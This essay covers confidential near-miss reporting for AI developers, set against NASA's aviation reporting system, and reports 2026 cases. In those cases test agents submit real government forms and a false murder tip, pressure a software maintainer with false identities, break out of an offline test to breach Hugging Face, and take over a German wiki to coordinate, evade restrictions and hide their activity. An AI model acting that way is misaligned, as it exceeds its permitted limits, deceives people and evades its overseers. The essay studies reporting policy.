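# Confidential near-miss reporting by AI developers to an independent body without enforcement powers

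## Near misses in AI development and how they came to light in 2026

In confidential near-miss reporting, people who work with a dangerous technology tell an outside body about failures that almost did damage. The body keeps the reporter's identity secret, looks for patterns and warns the rest of the field, but it cannot punish anyone. American aviation has had such a scheme, run by NASA, since 1976. A similar body for artificial intelligence is meant to address a problem that became clear in 2026. The companies that build the most capable AI models see them fail in private, and everyone else learns of the failures late or from the victim.

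Few companies train models at this level. The relevant ones here are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta. Their models can work as agents, operating a browser, running commands and filling in forms to complete a task, often with little human supervision. Most of the problems in 2026 occurred during training and testing, when developers set agents hard tasks and sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what the agents can do.

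Between July and October 2026 these four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests, according to the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The writer's own tally is more than 80, about half of which reached an outside party. Both figures come from one vendor, and cases are hard to count partly because no one has defined what counts as one. Twenty forms sent to one office could be one case or twenty.

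### Hazard, near miss and incident

A hazard is a condition that can cause harm, such as a test computer with an open route to the internet. A near miss is an event that could reasonably have led to harm, or to a loss of control over a system, but did not. For example, an agent on that computer tries to send a form to a real government office, but a network filter blocks it. An incident is an event in which harm or a breach of control occurs, such as the form reaching the office.

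On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published definitions of this kind for AI agents, as part of ten voluntary practices for handling failures during training and testing. The agencies were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (the National Security Agency). They call AI agents "SI agents" because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence".

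The agencies define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps humans able to oversee it. The limits may be explicit or implicit. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident "but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of ...", according to the text quoted by the National Law Review. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both, since an agent that exceeds its limits may break into someone else's computers, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include sending messages to outside parties, making financial transactions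 and moving physical machinery without authorisation.

An action counts as "uninstructed", in the wording that The Vanguard USA reports, if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides orders in a web page or document that the agent reads, or by a backdoor that someone has planted in the model. The agencies treat those actions as instructed, but by the wrong person. The distinction is sensible because an agent that obeys a criminal needs a different fix from one that departs from its task unprompted.

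The distinction is harder to apply at the time of an incident. BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, objected in a sponsored article that investigators often cannot know an agent's intent when the event happens. They have an account, its permissions and a log of actions, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in turning attention to accounts and permissions, but its objection is still valid. A developer that finds its agent on a stranger's website may need days to work out whether the page contained instructions for the agent, and until then it cannot say which definition applies.

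The agencies also set a lower threshold for an incident than a layperson might. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a control incident counts as one whether or not anybody outside the developer is harmed. An agent that exceeds its limits but does no damage has therefore had a control incident, but only a near miss in terms of harm. Other industries have dealt with this overlap by defining "incident" more broadly. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, found that US incident regimes in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences all count near misses or early signs of harm as incidents. He proposed that AI developers write out their argument that a system poses no threat to national security, and that any event that weakens a claim in that argument should count as an incident.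 However, his scheme covered only publicly deployed systems and would have excluded events in tests.

### Four events and where they fall

In October, Anthropic described a model that was assigned to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the model could not use the practice copy, it found the real website and submitted the form there. Separately, the US State Department said that an Anthropic test model had sent it 20 visa applications. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the department processed none of them because all 20 were incomplete. Hoefer treats the two accounts as describing the same incident. That is probably right, although PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not name the agency in its example.

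This case is the easiest to classify. The operator had limited the model to a practice environment, and nobody directed it to the live site. It was therefore a control incident, and a near miss in terms of harm.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area, and sent the form. The police website's spam filter caught it before any investigator read it. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's account that "the instructions did not rule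 out form submissions." Calling this a control incident therefore means relying on the word "implicit" and arguing that no operator would knowingly have let its model mislead a murder inquiry. That seems a fair reading, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether an event qualifies, and a cautious lawyer could read the same instructions the other way.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, 19 actions in all. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The attempted sabotage was a near miss, but the episode as a whole was a control incident because the agent had already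 exceeded the limits of the exercise by approaching a real person under false names. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for products on sale, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

The fourth event caused harm, but it is less clear that the models' actions were "uninstructed". In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. According to a TechRadar contributor, the test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The operator had asked for attacks and said that the targets were not real, so on a strict reading the models did as they were told. However,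 The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's later account listed "biased reasoning" among the failures, meaning that the models read the evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing. If a model explained away signs that a target was real, it was partly responsible for departing from its instructions.

None of the four cases is a clear example of a control near-miss, an attempt that the developer's own barriers stopped. Such attempts leave no victim and no outside evidence, such as a form on a government server. They are recorded in the developer's logs, among the blocked actions and refused commands that the agencies now ask developers to preserve. Developers disclosed some cases that never reached an outside party, about half of the total by TechRadar's count, but nobody outside the companies can say how many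 more attempts were stopped just before they reached one.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious event of the summer happened while OpenAI was testing its model GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI system can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests for the test. The agents were supposed to have no internet connection, but they found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

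The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, and on 16 July it announced publicly that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It then moved to contain them, and on 21 July it disclosed its conclusion in a public post quoted by Common Dreams.

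The July statement gave preliminary findings, and observers offered their own interpretations. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, said that the model had wanted to do well on an exam and had found that hacking the company was the easiest way to do it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the talk of "rogue" AI. In her view, people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy, when the system had been carrying out a task it was directed to do and had been given the access to do.

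A fuller account came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

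These details change what another developer should do. A developer that had heard only the July version might restrict access to its answer keys. One that had read the August version would have reason to examine the channels between agents and how much information a scoring program exposes about itself. The findings most useful to other developers came out six weeks after the attack ended.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

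### Three intervals

The delay between a failure and a useful warning has three parts: the time the developer takes to detect the failure, the time it then takes to tell the affected party or an authority, and the time from that report to a warning that others can act on. News coverage tends to give only the total, which hides how long each part took.

| Event | Event to detection | Detection to report | Report to warning others |
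|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI), 11–13 July | 7 to 9 days | 1 day at most | 1 day at most; the victim had already warned the public |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic), 18 July | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 84 days, together with the next interval | included in the 84 days | no separate figure |
| Gemini intrusions at three companies (Google), May | about four months in all, up to Google's confirmation | included in the four months | no separate figure |

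The Philadelphia dates are the most reliable because they come from a police statement, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reproduces. According to the statement, Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October. The company published its report two days later. The figures for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and for Gemini deserve less weight because they come only from TechRadar's contributor. It is also unclear whether Google's "confirmation" refers to informing the three companies or the public.

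The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The report was published 83 days after the tip, and for the first 72 of those days Anthropic did not know that anything had happened. A promise of confidentiality could at most have shortened the other 11 days, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Anthropic told the police that it shut down the automated test process when it found the tip, which suggests that the process had stayed in use until then.

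Some of the lag came from how Anthropic searched for cases. In July it began reviewing test transcripts, starting with cybersecurity tests. It looked first for events as serious as the intrusions it had already disclosed, and only later for milder cases in which a model had interacted with real websites in ways nobody intended. The later search found the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip. The first scan for serious cases covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, as SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic found that batch in August while gathering material for METR's investigation, and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. The intrusion had gone undetected for about seven months, and an outsider's request for records helped bring it to light.

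Sources disagree about how long the visa applications went undiscovered. PJ Media dates 19 of the 20 to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them all to May and August 2026. Anthropic discovered them in late September 2026, so the longest delay was more than a year by PJ Media's dates or about four months by HuffPost Greece's.

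Evidence can also be lost when a developer is slow to notify a victim. Many organisations keep their system logs for 90 days, as TechRadar's contributor notes, and by those figures OpenAI's notice to Australia arrived six days before that period ended. A victim that hears after four months may have nothing left to examine. This matters because the developer can see what its agent tried to do, but often only the victim can see what effect it had.

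### Whether near misses foretell accidents

The case for collecting near misses is that they happen more often than accidents (incidents that do serious harm), so a field can learn from them sooner, and that they share some of the same causes, so the lessons apply to both. Near misses can also show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas "the accident tells you what failed once", as Hoefer puts it.

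The idea goes back at least to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle and took from it the rule of thumb that reducing the number of accidents at the base would also reduce the number of major injuries at the tip.

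The events of 2026 offer some support for the idea that minor and serious incidents share causes. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for its cybersecurity tests and certain other high-risk ones. After it found the form submissions, it extended the measure to all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, HuffPost Greece reports. The company thus traced a trivial event (an unwanted form) and a grave one (a break-in) to the same hazard and applied the same fix. Had it found the forms first, they would have revealed the open connection before anyone's systems were harmed.

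The main doubt is that the rule of thumb often fails, because minor and severe events can have different causes. The standard example is the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers. An independent panel chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker reviewed BP's American refineries and reported in 2007 that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. Injury rates tracked accidents such as slips and falls, not hazards such as pressure in a distillation tower.

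The same could be true of AI agents. Twenty incomplete visa forms are evidence that a model will look for another route when its task is blocked, and that the route was open. But even ten thousand such forms would not have helped anyone predict the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents set up a message board and mounted an attack together. The forms might even have reassured people, because none of them caused harm.

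This is a good objection to counting near misses but a weaker one to reading the reports. The count is a poor measure because it rises when a developer searches harder, as Anthropic did between July and October. The details of which barrier failed and which held are what carry over from one event to the next. In the British test, the barrier that held was a maintainer who refused the code. In Philadelphia, it was a police spam filter. Officials there did not explain why the filter caught the tip, so it is unclear whether it would catch another.

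## The case for a reporting body that cannot punish

The people who set up a test usually know best why a barrier failed. Logs could show the open internet connection behind Anthropic's break-ins, but people had to explain the misunderstanding that had left it open. Supporters of confidential reporting argue that the most useful part of a near-miss report is often an admission, and that people will make one only to someone who cannot use it against them. They conclude that the body receiving reports must be separate from any enforcer.

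William Reynard, a former director of ASRS, made this argument at length in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. He wrote that accident investigators can usually establish what happened but struggle to establish why, because the pilots are often dead and survivors fear that an admission will ruin them in court. After a near miss, the people involved are alive and usually nobody has grounds to sue. Yet schemes for collecting near-miss reports, which dated back to the early 1940s, had been disappointing. Reynard blamed this mainly on people's reluctance to describe their own mistakes, especially to an authority that could discipline or fine them. He also thought that compulsory schemes might bring in more reports but of lower quality, because people who doubt how an authority will use their answers tend to answer superficially.

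An enforcer could try to encourage reporting by promising leniency, but reporters would have to trust it not to use their reports to punish them. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, made such a promise in 1975, and pilots did not believe it.

### How ASRS began

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a ridge in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Investigators then learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the ridge.

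That crew flew for United Airlines, and they had reported their escape. NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that they used a new internal scheme at United, which warned all its pilots, but no channel existed for warning other airlines. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, recalls that United had also told the FAA about the confusing clearances and that the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

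The crash is a good argument for sharing reports of near misses. It is a weaker argument for separating reporting from enforcement, because nobody involved kept quiet out of fear. The pilots told their employer and the employer told the regulator, but the warning went no further. Events the following year are better evidence for separation.

In May 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes or accidents. However, the reports went to FAA headquarters, and the FAA offered anonymity only on request and only as far as the law allowed.

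Most aviation organisations opposed the FAA's 1975 reporting programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near mid-air collisions. People in aviation had supplied the data for that study, and they believed that the FAA then refused to share it and manipulated or omitted some of it. Connell says that the 1975 programme received no reports in its first six months, while Eisenbraun mentions a "light flow", so the exact number is uncertain, but both describe a failure. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports and proposed NASA instead.

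NASA has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences, and its Ames Research Center in California was already studying human error in flying. NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976, with NASA running it and the FAA paying for it. NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). About 99 per cent of the reporters identified themselves, which suggests that few of them expected NASA to reveal their identities.

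The change of recipient is the obvious explanation for the difference, since the FAA had offered much the same waiver in 1975, but it was not the only change. The main organisations of pilots and controllers agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft out of the database. NASA also promoted the system. Without the endorsement of those organisations, a neutral recipient might have done little better than the FAA had.

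### One pilot's report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, recalls flying through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy Californian airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, and he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing came of it, but he had broken a rule, and he reported it to ASRS.

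Today a pilot in his position has ten days to file, counted from the violation or from when he became aware of it or should have. He describes what happened on a form, usually online, and gives his name and contact details in a section called the identification strip.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens after a report arrives. Staff stamp it with the date and time, and two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen it within five working days. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, they remove the identifying details and alert an organisation that can fix it, though NASA has no authority to order the repair.

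An analyst who needs more detail may telephone the pilot. This "call-back" is a major advantage of confidential reports over anonymous ones, which don't identify the reporter. According to Eisenbraun, about 16 per cent of reports in the late 1970s needed a call-back, and analysts reached about 70 per cent of those reporters.

NASA then returns the stamped strip to the pilot as proof that he filed and keeps no copy, so it no longer has a record of who he is. Staff delete any other details that could identify him, his employer or anyone else involved, and in published reports they often replace the airport's name with the made-up name ZZZ. Finally, NASA destroys the original report. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

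NASA forwards two kinds of report with the reporter's name still attached. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA. In the first three months, NASA passed on 12 accident reports. It also asked its lawyers whether one other report described a crime, and they decided it did not. According to Reynard, ASRS tells reporters when it has to forward their reports and explains why they have lost their protection.

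### The ban on use and the penalty waiver

The FAA gives reporters two protections. The first is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except where the information concerns a crime or an accident. A pilot's report therefore cannot start or strengthen a case against him, but the FAA may still investigate the same flight on the basis of a controller's complaint.

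The penalty waiver covers that situation. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if he meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
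- He can prove, normally with the stamped strip, that he reported to NASA within the ten days.

The finding itself stays on the pilot's record. He can file as many reports as he likes, but once the FAA has found a violation, he cannot count on the waiver again for five years.

"Inadvertent" is also narrower than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm's note, describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, upheld a ruling that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not cover him. The same word would cause problems in AI, where a developer may deliberately switch off a safeguard for a test and then be surprised by what the model does.

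The terms were looser at first:

| | FAA's own programme, 1975 | ASRS, 1976 to 1979 | ASRS today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | FAA | NASA | NASA |
| Time limit | 5 days | 5 days, or notice within 5 days and a full report within 15 | 10 days |
| Who escapes the penalty | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | The person who filed |
| What the waiver leaves out | Recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes, accidents | The same | Violations that were not inadvertent, crimes, accidents, lack of competence, a violation in the past five years |
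| Protection of the report | Anonymity on request, as far as the law allowed | A promise in the agreement between the agencies | A federal regulation, in force since 1979 |

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish what he called the waiver's "blanket immunity", because the agency believed it could not enforce its rules properly while one person's report protected everybody involved. NASA's early figures gave this worry little support. In the first three months the FAA had asked about 169 incidents, and NASA had matching reports for only 16. However, few pilots knew of the system then, and the share could have grown by 1979. Aviation groups protested, a congressional subcommittee took an interest, and the FAA settled for a narrower waiver. Reynard thought the compromise saved ASRS, because pilots would eventually have lost both the waiver and the reporting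 system if the broad waiver had stayed.

People who worked on ASRS have disagreed about how much the waiver matters. Reynard considered the ban on use essential but could imagine a successful system without the penalty waiver, and he recalled that the aviation community had not specifically asked for the waiver. According to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites, the FAA, aviation groups and ASRS managers had all judged the waiver "an absolutely critical incentive". Connell credits James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with insisting on strong immunity to get people talking. She also says that about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with broken rules. The people who filed those reports needed no waiver, so it cannot be the only reason that people file, though it may still be the deciding reason for many of the others.

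ASRS grew despite the narrower waiver. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days. According to NASA, it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots wrote just over half of those, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, and air traffic controllers 266, or 3 per cent. Controllers had supplied about a third of the reports in 1976. They now have a separate FAA programme, which probably accounts for much of the fall in their share.

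These totals show that people use the system, but they are a poor measure of danger, as are counts of AI near misses. Intake dropped from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop does not show that safety improved by the same amount.

### Proposals for AI

The idea of a neutral recipient for AI failures predates the events of 2026. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed a trusted third party that would sign a non-disclosure agreement with each developer, collect its private incidents and remove the identifying details. Researchers would then look for patterns in the resulting database. Brundage and colleagues were mainly worried about reputation. A developer that shares a failure bears the embarrassment alone while everyone else benefits from the lesson, so developers tend to publish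 their successes and keep quiet about their failures. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues reproduce the proposal in their collection of early writing on AI incident reporting for the Effective Altruism Forum.

In *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), Kris Shrishak, a technology researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, applied the aviation model to AI. He objected that existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on news reports, which appear after the harm and so do nothing to prevent it. He proposed a voluntary, confidential system with a form that is quick to fill in and limited immunity from fines for people who report. A trusted third party would issue a proof of submission, much as NASA returns the strip, and then remove the identifying details. He gave this as one reason the regulator should not run the database itself.

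The FAA's waiver for ASRS reporters excludes accidents, whereas Shrishak wants regulators to take account of a company's past near-miss reports if it later has a serious incident. This would give developers a reason to report early and often, because each report would earn some goodwill in case of a later disaster. It would also be harder to administer, because a regulator would have to decide how much credit a company deserves for reporting ten small failures and then causing a large one. The company might have reported the small ones just to earn that credit.

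He also wants the database to have regulatory support, because a privately run one cannot offer developers the incentive to report their own near misses. The scheme therefore cannot be fully independent of the regulator, which should not receive the reports but must grant the immunity.

Other writers have proposed confidentiality without separating the reporting body from the regulator. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) suggests that the government require some kinds of incident reports, and that many of them could stay confidential within a regulatory body. That might be enough for Brundage and colleagues, who feared bad publicity, but not for Reynard, who sees the regulator as the reader that reporters fear most.

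In August 2026 Accascina drew on his experience as a pilot to assess SAFE, a proposed exchange that an industry working group had just put out for comment. He agreed that developers need somewhere to describe failures without each one turning into a lawsuit or a publicity crisis. But he argued that the proposal lacks an equivalent of NASA, a public institution with no commercial interest in the outcome. Participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could take part only as observers. He would keep reports confidential and publish the lessons, with narrow exceptions that expire and that others can review. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks but could not decide alone whether publication is safe.

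The proposals from Brundage and colleagues, Shrishak, and Accascina all have companies report, whereas most ASRS reports come from individuals. Aviation companies that find they have broken the rules can disclose it to the FAA itself under its *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). ASRS is therefore a less direct precedent for protecting a company such as OpenAI than for protecting a pilot or a mechanic.

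### When a report is worth filing

The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate what a waiver can and cannot do for a company that considers only its own costs.

Suppose that a developer has a near miss in which it broke a rule. If it stays silent, there is a chance *q* that someone finds out. It would then pay a penalty *F* and suffer a loss of reputation *R*. The expected cost of silence is:

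*q*(*F* + *R*)

If the developer files a confidential report and qualifies for a waiver, it spends *c* on preparing the report. Someone may still discover the event by another route, in which case the developer suffers the loss of reputation but pays no penalty. There is also a chance *l* that the report itself leaks. The expected cost of reporting is:

*c* + *qR* + *lR*

Let *F* be 10, *R* 20, *c* 0.5 and *l* 0.01, except where the table changes them.

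| Case | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1, with a waiver | 3.0 | 2.7 | Report |
| *q* = 0.05, with a waiver | 1.5 | 1.7 | Silence |
| *q* = 0.1, no waiver | 3.0 | 3.8 | Silence |
| *q* = 0.05, with a waiver, *F* doubled to 20 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Report |
| *q* = 0.1, with a waiver, *R* raised to 100 | 11.0 | 11.5 | Silence |

Without a waiver, the developer pays the penalty whether the event comes out through discovery or through a leak, so reporting costs *c* + (*q* + *l*)(*F* + *R*). This is more than silence costs, whatever the values, because reporting adds the work of filing and the risk of a leak.

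With a waiver, subtracting one formula from the other shows that reporting is cheaper when:

*qF* > *c* + *lR*

The left side is the value of the waiver, which is the penalty a silent developer should expect to pay. With the original numbers the right side is 0.7, so reporting is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 7 per cent. The damage to reputation from discovery appears in both costs and cancels out, leaving only the damage from a leak. This is why silence is the better choice in the last row, and why a company with a lot of reputation to lose needs a body that almost never leaks.

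The calculation assumes that discovery hurts the company's reputation equally whether or not it had reported. In practice, the company might get some credit for reporting, or extra blame for telling only a body that must keep reports confidential.

A reporting body cannot raise *q* or *F* itself, so it depends on a separate enforcer. The waiver is worth nothing if no agency can fine a developer for an event (*F* is zero), and almost nothing if outsiders are unlikely to notice the event (*q* is close to zero). American pilots face a regulator that can suspend their licences and controllers who watch them on radar. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft without a report from its pilot, whereas the public knew nothing of that summer's AI failures until the companies chose to disclose them. He also doubted that lawmakers would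 offer AI companies immunity after so many disclosures of failed containment. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists, which is true but does not give developers a reason to contribute to it.

Flores overstates the case slightly, since Hugging Face detected its intruder and announced the breach before OpenAI did. An agent that breaks into another company may well leave a victim who notices, but if the developer's own filter stops the agent, there is no victim and perhaps no law has been broken, so both *q* and *F* may be near zero. A penalty waiver therefore gives developers the least reason to report pure near misses, which are the events a near-miss system most needs to collect.

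Developers need another reason to file those reports. A developer that gains a benefit *b* from filing will report when *qF* + *b* is greater than *c* + *lR*. That benefit must exceed 0.2 if *q* is 0.05, and 0.7 if *q* is zero.

A developer can learn from other companies' failures without reporting anything if the body publishes the lessons to everyone, as Accascina recommends and NASA does. A benefit meant to encourage reporting would have to go only to those who report. It might be an expert's help in working out what went wrong, or early access to warnings, although early access would mean keeping others waiting. GovAI, a research organisation, suggested payments in its 2020 response to a European Commission consultation on AI. Many pilots file reports without any such reward and with no violation to excuse, but they have a personal interest in the result because they may have to fly the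 same approach again next week.

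## The case for compulsory reporting to an authority with powers

Companies lack the personal stake that pilots have in reporting. A company whose agents have broken into a stranger's website has little to gain from saying so, and the worse the failure, the more an admission would hurt it. Advocates of compulsory reporting therefore expect a voluntary scheme to collect small failures and miss large ones. They also doubt that a body without powers could do much with a serious report, because a developer could refuse its request to stop a test or warn a victim.

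J.B. Branch, who directs work on federal AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, said the Hugging Face breach should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made a milder case for linking reports to regulatory powers in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argued for a system for reporting harms from AI already in use, partly because existing regulators could then deal with the risks it uncovered.

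### The German wiki

In May 2026, agents run by OpenAI took over parts of DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays an investigation by Reuters, reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. They used the site to discuss how to finish technical tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began removing pages in June, the agents created backup pages. LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to have read-only access but gained control through a web request, and that they made more than 18,000 posts.

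Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agents. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI. When Reuters published the story on 4 September, OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks.

OpenAI later said that it had not disclosed the activity because it did not consider it a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Both reasons are weak. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the activity as a hacking attempt. OpenAI disagreed, but it had applied its own definition in private, and nobody could have challenged its decision if the two researchers had not found the wiki. Having reported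 similar behaviour does not justify silence either, because a repeated failure is evidence that the problem is common or that an earlier fix did not work.

Accounts of OpenAI's investigation also conflict. ANI's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, while other employees, including legal advisers, opposed this. The account comes from four unnamed people. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

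It is unclear how much sooner the news would have arrived under a legal duty to report. Such a duty usually begins when the company discovers the event, and according to Reuters, officials learned of the wiki only weeks before September. However, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity by its agents in May. A warning that month that agents were using outside websites as message boards would have been useful to anyone running a large test in July.

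On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such cases, together with six reports. This is an improvement. Employees can now flag an event, but the company's own safety and alignment teams still decide whether to make it public. OpenAI said the six reports were not a comprehensive account of the cases it knew about.

### What a duty changes for a company

The invented numbers used earlier to illustrate a waiver can also illustrate a duty. Suppose that the law adds a penalty *P* for failing to report. As before, *q* is the chance that someone discovers an event the developer has kept quiet, *F* is the penalty for any rule that the developer broke, and *R* is the loss of reputation. The expected cost of silence becomes:

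*q*(*F* + *P* + *R*)

If the developer reports to an authority that also punishes the broken rule, it pays *F* for certain, plus the cost *c* of preparing the report. It loses its reputation only if someone discovers the event anyway or the report leaks, which has a chance *l*. Reporting is then cheaper when:

*qP* > *c* + *lR* + (1 − *q*)*F*

If the authority waives the penalty for developers that report, the last term disappears and the waiver itself becomes a reason to report:

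*q*(*F* + *P*) > *c* + *lR*

With the earlier values (*c* of 0.5, *l* of 0.01 and *R* of 20), the penalty for silence must be above these amounts to make reporting the cheaper choice:

| Event | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed, no waiver | Penalty needed, with a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule broken (*F* = 0) | 0.1 | 7 | 7 |
| No rule broken (*F* = 0) | 0.01 | 70 | 70 |
| Rule broken (*F* = 10) | 0.1 | 97 | None |
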